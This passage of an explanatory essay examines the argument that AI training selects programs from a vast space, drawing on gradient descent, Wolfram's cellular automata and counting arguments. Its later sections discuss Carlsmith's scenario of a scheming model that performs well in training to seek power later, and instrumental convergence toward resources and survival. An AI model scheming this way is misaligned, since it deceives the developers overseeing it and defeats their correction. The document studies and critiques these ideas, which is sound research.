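# The space of possible programs and whether trained AI systems are selected from it

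## What it means to select a program from a space of programs

Machine learning produces computer programs by searching for one that scores well on a test. Engineers use it for tasks whose rules nobody can write down in full, such as recognising a face or continuing a sentence. Leading AI systems come from a branch of it called deep learning, in which the program is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps whose outcome depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure sets the weights. Many writers on AI risk therefore describe training as selection from a vast space of possible programs, most of which have nothing to do with human purposes. Some conclude that a capable system found this way will probably not share human aims. How far the description supports that conclusion depends on what the space contains and how the selection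 works.

### Training as a search

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, explains the search with Tic-Tac-Toe. A programmer who plays too badly to write out the winning moves can still define the form that any strategy must take (it receives the moves so far and returns a legal next move), generate many strategies of that form, and have them play one another until a strong one turns up. This requires a search space of candidates, data or games to test them on, a numerical score, and an optimisation algorithm, which determines how the search moves from one candidate to the next. The simplest algorithm tries every candidate, which is infeasible with billions of weights, so deep learning uses a local search, which starts from one candidate and improves it by small changes.

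Cotra's toy network has three input numbers, two "neurons" in the middle and two outputs. Each neuron multiplies the three inputs by three weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. Each output then combines the two neurons' results in the same way. The network has ten weights in total, and every choice of values for them gives a candidate program. Training begins with random weights. For each weight, the computer works out how the error on the data would change if that weight rose a little. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient descent. The common version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of data at each step.

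Engineers fix the architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect), the data and the error measure, and gradient descent sets the weights. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, called the result a new kind of software in *Software 2.0* (2017). On his account, a traditional programmer picks out one point in program space by writing code line by line, while the builder of a neural network states a goal, writes a rough skeleton, and has the computer search the part of program space that the skeleton allows. When the network fails on a rare case, its builders add examples of that case to the data instead of correcting a line of code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes AI made this way as "Grown, Not Crafted". *Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to the book, adds that the readable code in an AI company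 is the code that adjusts the weights, and that understanding this code is different from understanding the AI.

Training selects today's language models in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In pretraining, developers train a network on a huge amount of text and other material. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, define the task as predicting what comes next in a document, and call the resulting network a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights to bring the model's answers closer to what the developers want, for instance by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The selection criterion therefore changes between the stages, and post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced. Marks and colleagues think the evidence favours the view that post-training mostly brings out and refines one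 of the many characters the network learned to imitate in pretraining, although it could in principle build the assistant's character from scratch.

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training who supports a pause in AI development, states the selection view plainly in *AI is found, not designed*. When people ask why anyone would program an AI to be dangerous, she answers that nobody programs it. In her account, engineers build the process that finds AI minds, and data centres exist to search the possible settings of trillions of parameters. Most settings would not work as minds, though a few may be highly capable. She likens gradient descent to natural selection because both proceed by small local improvements, and she warns that engineers can find a mind without knowing what it can do.

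Elmore is right about how the work is divided between engineer and search, and Karpathy, who was celebrating the method, divided it in much the same way. Her description of the search is less precise. Gradient descent follows one path from a random starting point and tests only the settings along it, so it misses any excellent setting far from that path. Elmore also says that the search moves towards settings that describe human data better and better, "more and more like a human mind". If so, the test itself contains a good deal of human content, which ought to affect the result. She also invites readers to think of the parameter settings as "all of the possible minds", which treats several different spaces as one.

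### Programs, functions and parameters

Program space is the set of all programs that someone could write in some language or implement on some machine. A function, in the mathematical sense, assigns an output to every possible input but does not specify how to compute it. Parameter space is the set of all possible settings of one network's weights, and each setting is a single point in it.

Different programs can compute the same function. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and another can get the same answer by calculating *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A programmer can also pad any program with idle instructions, so every function that has a program has infinitely many, and we can't count functions by counting programs. The distinction between programs and functions matters for AI because some of the most worrying claims are about programs. *Risks from Learned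 Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, and the network it produces may be another, with its own objective. Whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal steps, because a big enough lookup table could produce the same outputs without searching.

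In *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (2018), the mathematician Daniel Murfet distinguishes a space of programs from a mere set, though people often use "space" for both. A space in the fuller sense has a notion of nearness. Ordinary code lacks a useful one, because changing a single bit can completely alter what a program does, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in a passage that Murfet quotes. Neural networks are an exception, since a slight change to the weights usually changes the error only slightly. Gradient descent depends on this, so it works in a smooth and rather special region of program space, and what is typical of programs in general may not be typical there.

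Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each weight setting θ to the function *f*_θ that the network computes. This map, too, sends many points to one function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives two standard reasons. First, the network adds up the contributions of a layer's neurons, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so swapping two neurons along with all their weights and offsets leaves the output unchanged. Second, if a neuron passes positive sums through unchanged and cuts negative ones to zero, then multiplying its incoming weights and offset by any positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α also leaves the output unchanged. *Symmetry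 in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) catalogues similar symmetries in most common network components, including the attention mechanism central to language models.

Forty neurons in one layer can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways without changing the function the network computes. But reordering does not favour any function over another, because it leaves each function's share of parameter space unchanged. One has to measure whether some functions have bigger shares than others.

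### An example with seven inputs

A device with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output has 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations. A function for this device assigns a yes or no to each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) choose one of these functions as a target, train networks on its answers for 64 of the 128 combinations, and test them on the other 64.

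The training data fix 64 answers and leave 64 open, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, fit the data perfectly, and only one of them is the target. On any unseen case, half of these functions return yes and half return no, so a learner that picks one at random is guessing. The unbiased learner that Mingard and colleagues include for comparison indeed does no better than chance. A random pick has about a one in 220 billion chance of getting at least 58 of the 64 unseen cases right.

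Trained networks do much better than this when the target is simple. They generalise, meaning they perform well on inputs absent from their training. Something other than the data must make training favour some of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ candidates that fit over others. Researchers call this the inductive bias, and it can come from the architecture, the starting weights or the way gradient descent updates the weights. Averaged over all possible targets, every learner does equally badly on unseen cases, so an inductive bias helps only where it matches the regularities of the task.

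Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier measured how unevenly functions share the parameter space of a network of this kind, with the same seven inputs and two layers of 40 neurons. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions had equal shares. Their fitted curve gives the most common function roughly 1% of all draws, compared with about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for an equal share, and they estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws cannot reveal functions much rarer than one in ten billion. But even the directly observed part shows that counting functions is a very poor guide to how much of parameter space each one occupies. The common functions tend to have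 short descriptions, a pattern known as simplicity bias. Training a network is different from drawing its weights at random, so these shares alone do not determine which function gradient descent finds.

### The argument in numbered steps

A system's alignment concerns which objectives it pursues. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it pursues unintended objectives, and developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives that its developers intend. "Robustly" is the demanding word, because it covers situations that the developers never tried. With that in hand, the argument from program space runs as follows:

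1. The space of possible programs holds many sophisticated systems that are indifferent to human purposes.
2. Training selects a program from this space by its performance.
3. Good performance does not single out the systems that share human aims.
4. So alignment needs something more than selection for performance.

The conclusion leaves open what the "something more" is and whether developers already have it. The inductive bias of neural networks might supply some of it, and so might the human origin of the training text. The stronger claim that a capable system will *probably* not share human aims also requires the assumption that training selects the indifferent candidates roughly in proportion to their numbers. This is a counting argument, and an argument of the same form fails in the seven-input example. Almost all the functions that fit the data there are wrong about the remaining inputs,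 but networks learning a simple target still find good ones. That failure is little reassurance, because a bias that suits simple yes/no rules may not favour human aims at all, and one would need separate evidence that it does.

Surveys of very simple programs, such as Stephen Wolfram's well-known ones, and conceptual arguments about the range of possible minds both bear on the first premise. They can show that complex behaviour does not require a human purpose behind it, but not how often gradient descent finds systems of this kind, particularly since the simple programs lack the smoothness that gradient descent relies on.

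The useful evidence on the second premise comes from mathematical work that weights programs by their length and from experiments that draw networks at random. Hardly anyone disputes that training rewards performance. These methods can clarify the inductive bias that operates alongside that reward, and therefore how misleading it is to say only that training "selects by performance".

The argument depends most on its third premise, and a similar problem occurs in ordinary engineering. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that models with equal scores on held-out data (new examples from the same source as the training data) often behaved very differently in real-world conditions. They argue that if the training process responds only to that score, it makes an arbitrary choice among the models that achieve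 it. This supports the premise for behaviour in general, but the study predates today's language models and did not examine aims. Experiments on current models and records of their behaviour in use provide more direct evidence. Inspecting trained networks could in principle be more direct still, because it examines the program itself, while behaviour reveals only part of the function. The premise also depends heavily on how performance is defined. If the score already rewards doing what people want across a wide range of situations, fewer indifferent systems will score well, and a definition of capability that leaves this out makes the premise true almost by definition.

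One response to this conclusion is to leave alignment unsolved and rely on control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control, but that researchers dispute whether such measures can be sufficient for highly capable systems. The other response is to improve the selection, chiefly through post-training, and to check the result by observing how models behave. These checks cover only a finite number of cases, so the developer is in roughly the same position as the learner who had 64 known answers.

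## What surveys of very simple programs show

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist by training who created Mathematica, makes the most concrete case for the first premise, that the space of possible programs holds many sophisticated systems indifferent to human purposes. In the early 1980s he began to list the simplest programs he could think of and run every one. Some of them did a great deal, though he recalls in *A New Kind of Science*, a 2017 essay that shares its title with his 2002 book, that he would have expected them to do "not much". He has spent much of his career since exploring what he calls the computational universe, the set of all possible programs.

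### Rule 30 by hand

An elementary cellular automaton consists of a row of cells, each black or white, and a rule for producing the next row. A cell's new colour depends on three old colours, its own and those of its two neighbours. With 1 for black and 0 for white, three cells can form 2³ = 8 patterns. A rule gives one new colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight new colours as a binary number. Rule 30 gets its number from 00011110, which is 30 in binary:

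| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

According to the table, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour, and otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour.

Start with a single black cell in an endless white row. That cell and its neighbours form the pattern 010, so it stays black. The white cell to its left has the pattern 001 and the one to its right has 100, so both turn black, and the second row is 111. For the third row, the patterns from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The first six rows are:

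```
     1
    111
   11001
  1101111
 110010001
11011110111
```

The left edge stays fairly regular as the triangle grows, but the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, has no evident pattern. Wolfram ranks it among the best known generators of apparent randomness.

Most of the 256 rules produce much duller patterns than this. In 32 of them a lone black cell never spreads, because any white cell with fewer than two black neighbours stays white. Rule 250 produces a checkerboard. Rule 90, which makes a cell black when exactly one of its neighbours is black, draws triangles nested inside triangles. Wolfram also started the rules from random rows instead of a single cell, and sorted the results into four classes: rows that become uniform, rows that settle into fixed or repeating patterns, rows that keep looking random, and rows in which small structures move about and collide on a regular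 background. Notes on one of his talks, IEET's *Day 1 Afternoon of H Summit*, also record that most programs of this type have straightforward output.

Even in Wolfram's own survey, only a minority of programs behave in complicated ways. He was struck that programs with only eight yes/no choices did so at all. He also reports finding complicated behaviour whenever he lists programs of another kind and sets aside those whose behaviour is obviously trivial. When he calls it common, he means common among the programs that remain.

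### Rule 110 and universal computation

Rule 110 provides much better evidence of sophistication than output that merely looks random. Under this rule, a white cell copies its right neighbour, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. The rule belongs to Wolfram's class of rules that produce moving structures. Small persistent patterns drift across a repeating background at different speeds, and when they collide, they can disappear, change or pass through one another.

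Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram in the 1990s, proved that these collisions are enough for universal computation and published the proof in 2004. Given a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that any computer can. His proof uses a simple machine called a cyclic tag system, which has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of other strings. At each step, the machine deletes the first symbol of its string. If that symbol was 1, it also adds the current list item to the end. Then it moves to the next list item, returning to the top after the last. Suppose the string is 10 and the list is 011, 10. The first step deletes the 1 and adds 011, which gives 0011. The second step deletes a 0 and adds nothing, which leaves 011.

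Machines of this sort can imitate Alan Turing's idealised computer, although very slowly, so Cook only had to build one out of rule 110's drifting patterns. The middle of his starting row holds the string, with one arrangement of patterns for each 1 and another for each 0. The right side holds the list, repeated forever. An endless, regular stream of patterns comes from the left and fixes newly added symbols in place. The rule is the same for every computation, so everything specific to testing for prime numbers or sorting names is in the starting row. If rule 110 starts from a single black cell instead, it produces a few thousand rows of complicated collisions and then settles into repetition.

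### Irreducibility and equivalence

Some patterns can be predicted without computing every row. In rule 90, started from one black cell, row *t* can have black cells only at every second position. If these positions are numbered *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on from the left edge, cell *k* is black exactly when the binomial coefficient "*t* choose *k*" is odd. This happens exactly when the binary form of *t* has a 1 in every place where the binary form of *k* does. Finding a cell in row 1,000,000 therefore takes a comparison of two numbers of at most twenty binary digits, instead of a computation of the million rows before it.

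Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when finding its state after *n* steps takes about as much work as running all *n* steps. Part of this has been proven for rule 110. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Because rule 110 can imitate any program, no general method can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting rule 110 is as hard as any problem in the class that computers can solve in reasonable time. If running many processors in parallel could drastically speed up this prediction, it could do the same for every problem in that class, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

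These theorems are about the hardest starting rows, and they don't cover rule 30. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about rule 30's centre column, including whether the column ever starts to repeat and whether computing its *n*th cell requires about *n* steps of computation. The irreducibility of rule 30, his best-known example, was still a conjecture more than three decades after he found the rule.

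The Principle of Computational Equivalence makes the bolder claim that "above an extremely low threshold, all processes correspond to computations of equivalent sophistication". Rule 30, a hurricane and a human brain would then all be equally sophisticated. Irreducibility would follow, because a brain could not work out the result of an equally sophisticated process faster than the process itself produces it. Wolfram concedes that "It might not be true". In the talk *Mining the Computational Universe*, Wolfram (2019) said the evidence builds up case by case, as one simple system after another proves to be universal. Cook's theorem is the outstanding case, but it proves universality for only one rule, along with its mirror image and its negatives.

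The principle does not follow from logic alone. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some problems no program can solve are still strictly easier than Turing's halting problem. A system built around such a problem would be neither simple nor universal. The known examples are artificial, so the principle is in effect a conjecture that nothing like them occurs in nature or in a survey of simple rules. The conjecture is reasonable, but people who cite the principle in arguments about AI should know that it is unproven.

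### Mining for useful programs

If sophisticated computation is this easy to find, engineers can sometimes search for it instead of building it. *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (Wolfram, 2016) describes the method, which is to state a purpose, run through as many as a trillion small programs, and keep one that serves the purpose. Wolfram's company has used such searches to find random number generators and to look for short programs whose output matches a given musical style. Wolfram found rule 30 almost at once, but finding the simplest axiom system for logic took a search of about 100,000 candidates, and other searches have taken millions or trillions. The programs found this way often work without anyone fully understanding how, and Wolfram compares them to a drug that doctors know is effective without knowing why.

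Wolfram said in 2019 that sophisticated computation is easy to get and that the challenge is to pick out the part that serves some human purpose. He called nature "an example of computation without goals". He had argued in 2016 that a machine that thought as well as any brain would still lack human goals, because these come from a particular biology, psychology and cultural history. Wolfram thus makes both claims in the first premise, that sophisticated systems are abundant and that they are indifferent.

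Wolfram drew a fairly calm conclusion from it at the time. In his account, people supply the goals and machines carry them out, so the main problem is saying precisely what we want. He expected people to get into the habit of following machines' advice, because it was good, well before any machine took over.

This conclusion assumes that whatever the search finds will have the goal the search was given. Some of Wolfram's listeners in 2019 doubted that assumption. When Wolfram said that philosophical questions about what machines should do end up as code, the physicist Frank Wilczek objected that nobody writes the code of a neural network. Wolfram replied that defining the goal and letting the machine work out the rest is effectively writing code. Wilczek said this was like claiming one can "code a baby". Caroline Jones, another participant, gave the example of telling a network that the earth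 would be better off with fewer people, and said the entire ethical question is how the network gets there.

Wilczek and Jones have the stronger argument. Mining works well where a test can establish whether the program found is the one wanted. For example, a mathematician can prove whether a proposed axiom system yields all of logic. A training score cannot establish whether a program will do what is wanted in unseen cases, no matter how clearly the goal is stated.

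### Sophistication is not the pursuit of a goal

Wolfram's surveys don't measure whether programs pursue goals, which is what the worry about AI concerns. A rough sign of goal pursuit is that a system reaches the same outcome from different starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance. A thermostat does this with hardly any computation, while rule 30 computes a great deal and never does it. This can be proved from the rule itself. If two rows differ in a few cells, the cell just to the right of the rightmost difference has a changed left neighbour, while its own colour and its right neighbour's are the same in both rows. Under rule 30, changing only the left neighbour always reverses the result. The rightmost difference therefore moves one cell to the right at every step, and the disturbed row never returns to its original course.

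Wolfram would question the test, because he thinks almost any process can be described either by its mechanism or by its purpose. A thrown ball obeys the equations of motion at every instant, and it also follows the path that satisfies the principle of least action. In 2019, after Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist in the audience, objected that nature has such extremal principles but doesn't have goals, Wolfram said that which description to use is often a matter of economy.

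Whether ascribing a purpose to a program makes its behavior simpler to explain is a usable standard, and it separates cases that Wolfram tends to run together. Ascribing a purpose to rule 30 gives no simpler account of its pattern. Ascribing the goal of winning to a strong chess program simplifies the account enormously, since someone who cannot foresee a single one of its moves can still predict that it will beat a beginner. The program may be irreducible in its details and quite predictable in its outcome, and people worried about AI care about the outcome. So even if the principle of computational equivalence is true, it does not make the weather and a chess program equivalent in the respect that matters for AI risk.

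A universal rule can run a goal-directed program if given the right input, but that does not make the rule itself a goal-directed program. For Rule 110 to run such a program, somebody must translate the program into a starting row and know where in the later rows to read the answer. The starting row determines what the rule computes. A laptop's processor is universal in the same way, and nobody can tell from the processor alone whether the machine will play chess or do the payroll.

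Wolfram points out that present kinds of neural networks are also universal, in that they can emulate what any other system does. The point about inputs applies here too, because the architecture could run nearly any program, and the weights, which come from training, determine which one it runs. Universality does guarantee that the space contains goal-directed programs with no regard for people, since somebody could write one. This establishes a weak form of the first premise, that such programs exist. It is harder to conclude from universality that there are many, and universality can't establish what proportion of capable programs they make up.

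### The discussion with Yudkowsky

Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed these questions for more than four hours in *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the programme's summary, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens human existence, mainly because alignment is hard and it may develop goals that diverge from human values. MIRI (2025), the research institute he co-founded, reports that he dislikes the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would talk of "asteroid risk" with an asteroid heading straight for Earth. Wolfram accepted that AI might be dangerous but doubted that AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears.

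A listener who largely shares Yudkowsky's fears described his argument with Wolfram in *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By this account, Wolfram spent a long time on what it means for a machine to "want" something and whether the word treats the machine as a person. He also argued that a mind running a million times faster than ours might not share our concept of space, and that its physics could be alien to us and still valid. The listener found this irrelevant, because people can describe whatever the machine does in their own terms and ask whether they would survive it.

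The two made more progress once they talked about steering, meaning the outcomes a system pushes the world towards, whatever goes on inside it. Wolfram considered how small accidental quirks in a learning algorithm might lead to unwanted behaviour later. According to the listener, he then supposed that an AI would probably have at least one subgoal that nobody intended, and asked whether an arbitrary goal is, on average, lethal. His intuition was that it isn't. He compared the space of goals with the range of possible mollusc shells, where, if every possible shape is filled in, each ends up with some role in its environment.

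The listener explained the different intuition on Yudkowsky's side, which is that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and a better chance of survival. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to seek both, and people might be in the way. This could happen without a coding error. The listener was not wholly convinced either, and was more concerned about human incompetence at building AI to specification than about any danger inherent in goals.

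Neither man persuaded the other, although *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blog post by another listener, says that they did "find one another" by the fourth hour. Towards the end, Wolfram asked Yudkowsky to firm up his rough estimates because they had no shared intuition. One commenter on the LessWrong post heard Wolfram say in his closing remarks that he "could be convinced".

Another commenter complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility when Yudkowsky's argument may not depend on it. The complaint seems fair. As the chess program illustrates, irreducibility makes it hard to check in advance what a system will do, but it doesn't make the system any less likely to steer. The shells are also a poor comparison, because a shell pursues no goal and a shape that suits no environment dies out with the animal. If a system were more capable than people, its goals might not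 be weeded out in this way.

Still, Wolfram asked the right question. "On average" is undefined without a way to weight the goals, and neither intuition provides one. His surveys can't provide one either, because they count rules, and no one can infer a list of goals from a list of rules.

### From enumeration to training

Listing every program also quickly becomes impossible. If cells can have three colours instead of two, three neighbouring cells can form 27 patterns, each with three possible results. The number of rules rises from 256 to 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion, which is more than the trillion programs in Wolfram's large searches. A language model has far too many possible settings to list this way.

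Wolfram says that training works differently. In his account, a neural network "isn't venturing too far across the computational universe" because only its parameters change, and networks become harder to train the more they resemble discrete programs. Rule 30 is close to the worst case for gradient descent, because altering one cell causes changes that spread to the right without end.

He nevertheless calls the success of neural networks a "spectacular endorsement" of his ideas. It does support one of them, that a search can find rich and useful programs that nobody designed or fully understands. Surveys of simple programs also show that complicated behaviour can arise from a simple program with no purpose behind it. But these results show only that such programs exist. The surveys count every rule once, and Valle Pérez and colleagues showed with random draws that counting this way is a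 poor guide even to untrained networks.

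## Arguments from the number of possible minds and goals

Other writers have reasoned directly about the range of possible minds and the goals they could have, without surveying possible programs. Over forty years, their argument has changed from a warning against assuming that other minds resemble ours into a prediction about what training will produce.

### From a map of minds to a thesis about goals

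In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which set out the task of describing that space. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, starts from Sloman's paper and equates minds with software, which makes the space of minds a part of program space. He then proves that there are infinitely many minds. But the number of programs is infinite even if they differ only in added code that does nothing, so the proof doesn't show what share of minds has any particular property.

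Yudkowsky drew a well-known map of the space of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). On his map, all human minds fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. The dot is surrounded by minds that may be much smarter than ours but that we would still recognise as people, then by whatever such people might grow into, and then by everything else, including AI systems too strange to fit any of these groups. He argues that "AI" is hardly a category, and that two AI designs may have less in common than a person and a petunia.

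Yudkowsky supports this by counting the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion of them, a number with about 300 billion digits. Any one of them could be a counterexample to a claim that all minds do something or that no minds do, so he concludes that people should avoid both kinds of claim.

This argument is loose as arithmetic. No program of any length can solve Turing's halting problem, and that generalisation is true despite having infinitely many "chances" to be false. Yudkowsky allows for such cases by restricting himself to logically consistent properties. But his rule is about "all" and "none", so it doesn't settle the worry about AI, which is about "most" minds, or more exactly "most of those that training would find". In the same post, he even urges readers to work out what a mind will do from how that particular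 mind is made, which is close to what critics of the later argument ask for.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) moved the discussion from minds to goals. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (something a system pursues for its own sake). *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later work, describes a few exceptions covered by the word "almost". A complicated goal may require a fairly complicated mind, and a system whose final goal is to become less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long.

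If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't assume that any sufficiently clever system would work out the right values and adopt them. Bostrom pairs it with the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Yudkowsky relied on the same idea in his discussion with Wolfram.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often each one occurs. Similarly, a person of any height can speak any language, but knowing where a tall man at a Lisbon bus stop grew up tells us much more about which language he speaks than knowing how many languages exist.

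Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes a prediction, so it has to argue from what is possible to what is probable. Its online supplement asks why an AI would steer toward anything other than what its developers trained it to steer toward, and answers: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." This is the third premise of the argument from program space, that good performance does not single out the systems that share human aims. The prediction also requires a reason to think that training will probably produce one of the wrong systems.

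### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

The most careful attempt at that step concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins. The model pursues goals and understands how its training works. Four kinds of model could then score well: one that values the gold coins, one that values something that nearly always comes with them, one that values the reward itself, and a schemer. The schemer values something beyond the current episode of training, such as the number of paperclips over all time, and collects coins because a high score now should help it get paperclips later. It might, for instance, expect training to leave its goal unchanged as long as it scores well.

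What he calls the strict counting argument then runs:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal in order to score well.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and score well, because paperclips, staples and universal happiness all give it the same reason to collect coins now.
3. In that sense, more schemers than non-schemers score well.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

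Carlsmith presents this argument but doesn't rely on it. He doubts step 4, which works if SGD is equally likely to pick any individual high-scoring model. SGD may instead favour one class of models over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob ate Chinese food last night, because he may prefer Mexican.

The hazy counting argument is the version he finds compelling. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, at least if scheming is a good strategy for pursuing long-term goals. So unless somebody can explain why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He calls this "not especially principled" and adds in a footnote that he may find it compelling partly because people around him take scheming so seriously.

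The number of goals still matters in the hazy version of the counting argument. A model could in principle behave well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives that possibility no special weight because far fewer goals lead to it than to scheming.

Carlsmith's overall estimate is about a 25% chance that a model will be scheming, given that it is goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat better than human level, and trained by today's basic methods on long real-world tasks. He reached this figure by weighing two reactions, not by calculation. Goals that would motivate scheming look alarmingly common among possible goals, but "this model scores well because it wants power later" is a rather specific story about any actual model. He also considers whether SGD's preference for simple solutions would favour schemers, and gives that argument little independent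 weight.

Carlsmith recognizes that counting can mislead. Factories routinely produce cars, even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Purely to illustrate how few training steps it can take to overcome huge odds, he makes up a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals for each goal that scores well but isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the goals still in play, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a very large training run may well have a million steps.

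However, a step can halve the field only if something about the discarded goals makes SGD move away from them, most obviously a worse score. Schemers score well by definition, so training can select against them mainly where scheming has a drawback. Carlsmith thinks it probably does, because a schemer has to work out that it should play along and then keep checking whether to stop, which uses computation that could have gone into the task. If the extra computation is too small to affect the score, the million steps may contribute nothing to the choice.

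### Why the same reasoning predicts that networks cannot generalise

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered Carlsmith by applying his reasoning to whether trained networks overfit, meaning that they match their training data but fail on other data. It is well known that they usually don't. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on unseen data, while one that overfits can do almost anything there. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and by the logic of the strict argument we should expect SGD to select one.

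Their example is the addition of two numbers of up to four digits. Each number runs from 0 to 9,999, which gives 10,000² = 10⁸ possible pairs. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers to each problem. The number of possible functions is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000) ≈ 1.10 × 10^(430,100,828).

The network in the experiment that they cite, by Caballero and colleagues, trained on 992 problems. These fix 992 answers and leave the rest open, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

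19,999^(99,999,008) ≈ 2.75 × 10^(430,096,561).

The training data have removed some 4,267 digits from a 430-million-digit number. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions that get more than half of the test problems right is too small for standard software to compute. If every remaining pair counts as a test problem, a rough estimate using logarithms is one in 10^(185,000,000). Trained networks still generalise to the test problems.

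The addition example raises the same puzzle as the seven-input device, but shows more clearly how large the failure is. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks can express more functions, nearly all of them bad, but usually generalise better than narrow ones when engineers scale the training settings to match. Bad networks do exist in parameter space, since researchers have deliberately trained some that are close to the good ones.

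The parody refutes the strict argument. Its premises are firmer than the original's, because we can count functions on pairs of numbers exactly, but nobody has a list of possible goals. Anyone who accepts step 4 for schemers has to explain why the same step fails for addition.

The parody is less effective against the hazy argument. Belrose and Pope construct a hazy version of the parody (there are "lots of ways" to overfit, so overfitting deserves substantial weight) and point out that experience has refuted it. But that experience comes from testing networks on fresh examples from the same source as their training data. An overfitted network fails such a test, while a competent schemer would pass it for as long as it saw an advantage in doing so. Neural networks' excellent record of generalising is therefore not direct evidence about which of two models SGD favours when both generalise.

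### Bertrand's chords

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them. They think the rule is false. Each face of a die comes up equally often because manufacturers design dice that way, so dice don't support the rule. The rule predicts that dice will often balance on a corner if it is applied to every angle at which a die could come to rest, and it gives every event a probability of one half if the possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't".

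The classic demonstration, which they mention in a footnote, comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw a circle of radius *r*, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points of the circle. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? Each side of the triangle passes the centre at a distance of *r*/2, and chords get shorter the further they are from the centre. So a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within *r*/2 of the centre. At least three ways of drawing it seem fair:

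- Choose two points at random on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is long only if the second point lands on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a radius at random, then a point at random along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is long if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
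- Choose a point at random anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is long if the point falls inside a smaller circle of radius *r*/2. That circle has area π(*r*/2)², a quarter of π*r*², so the probability is 1/4.

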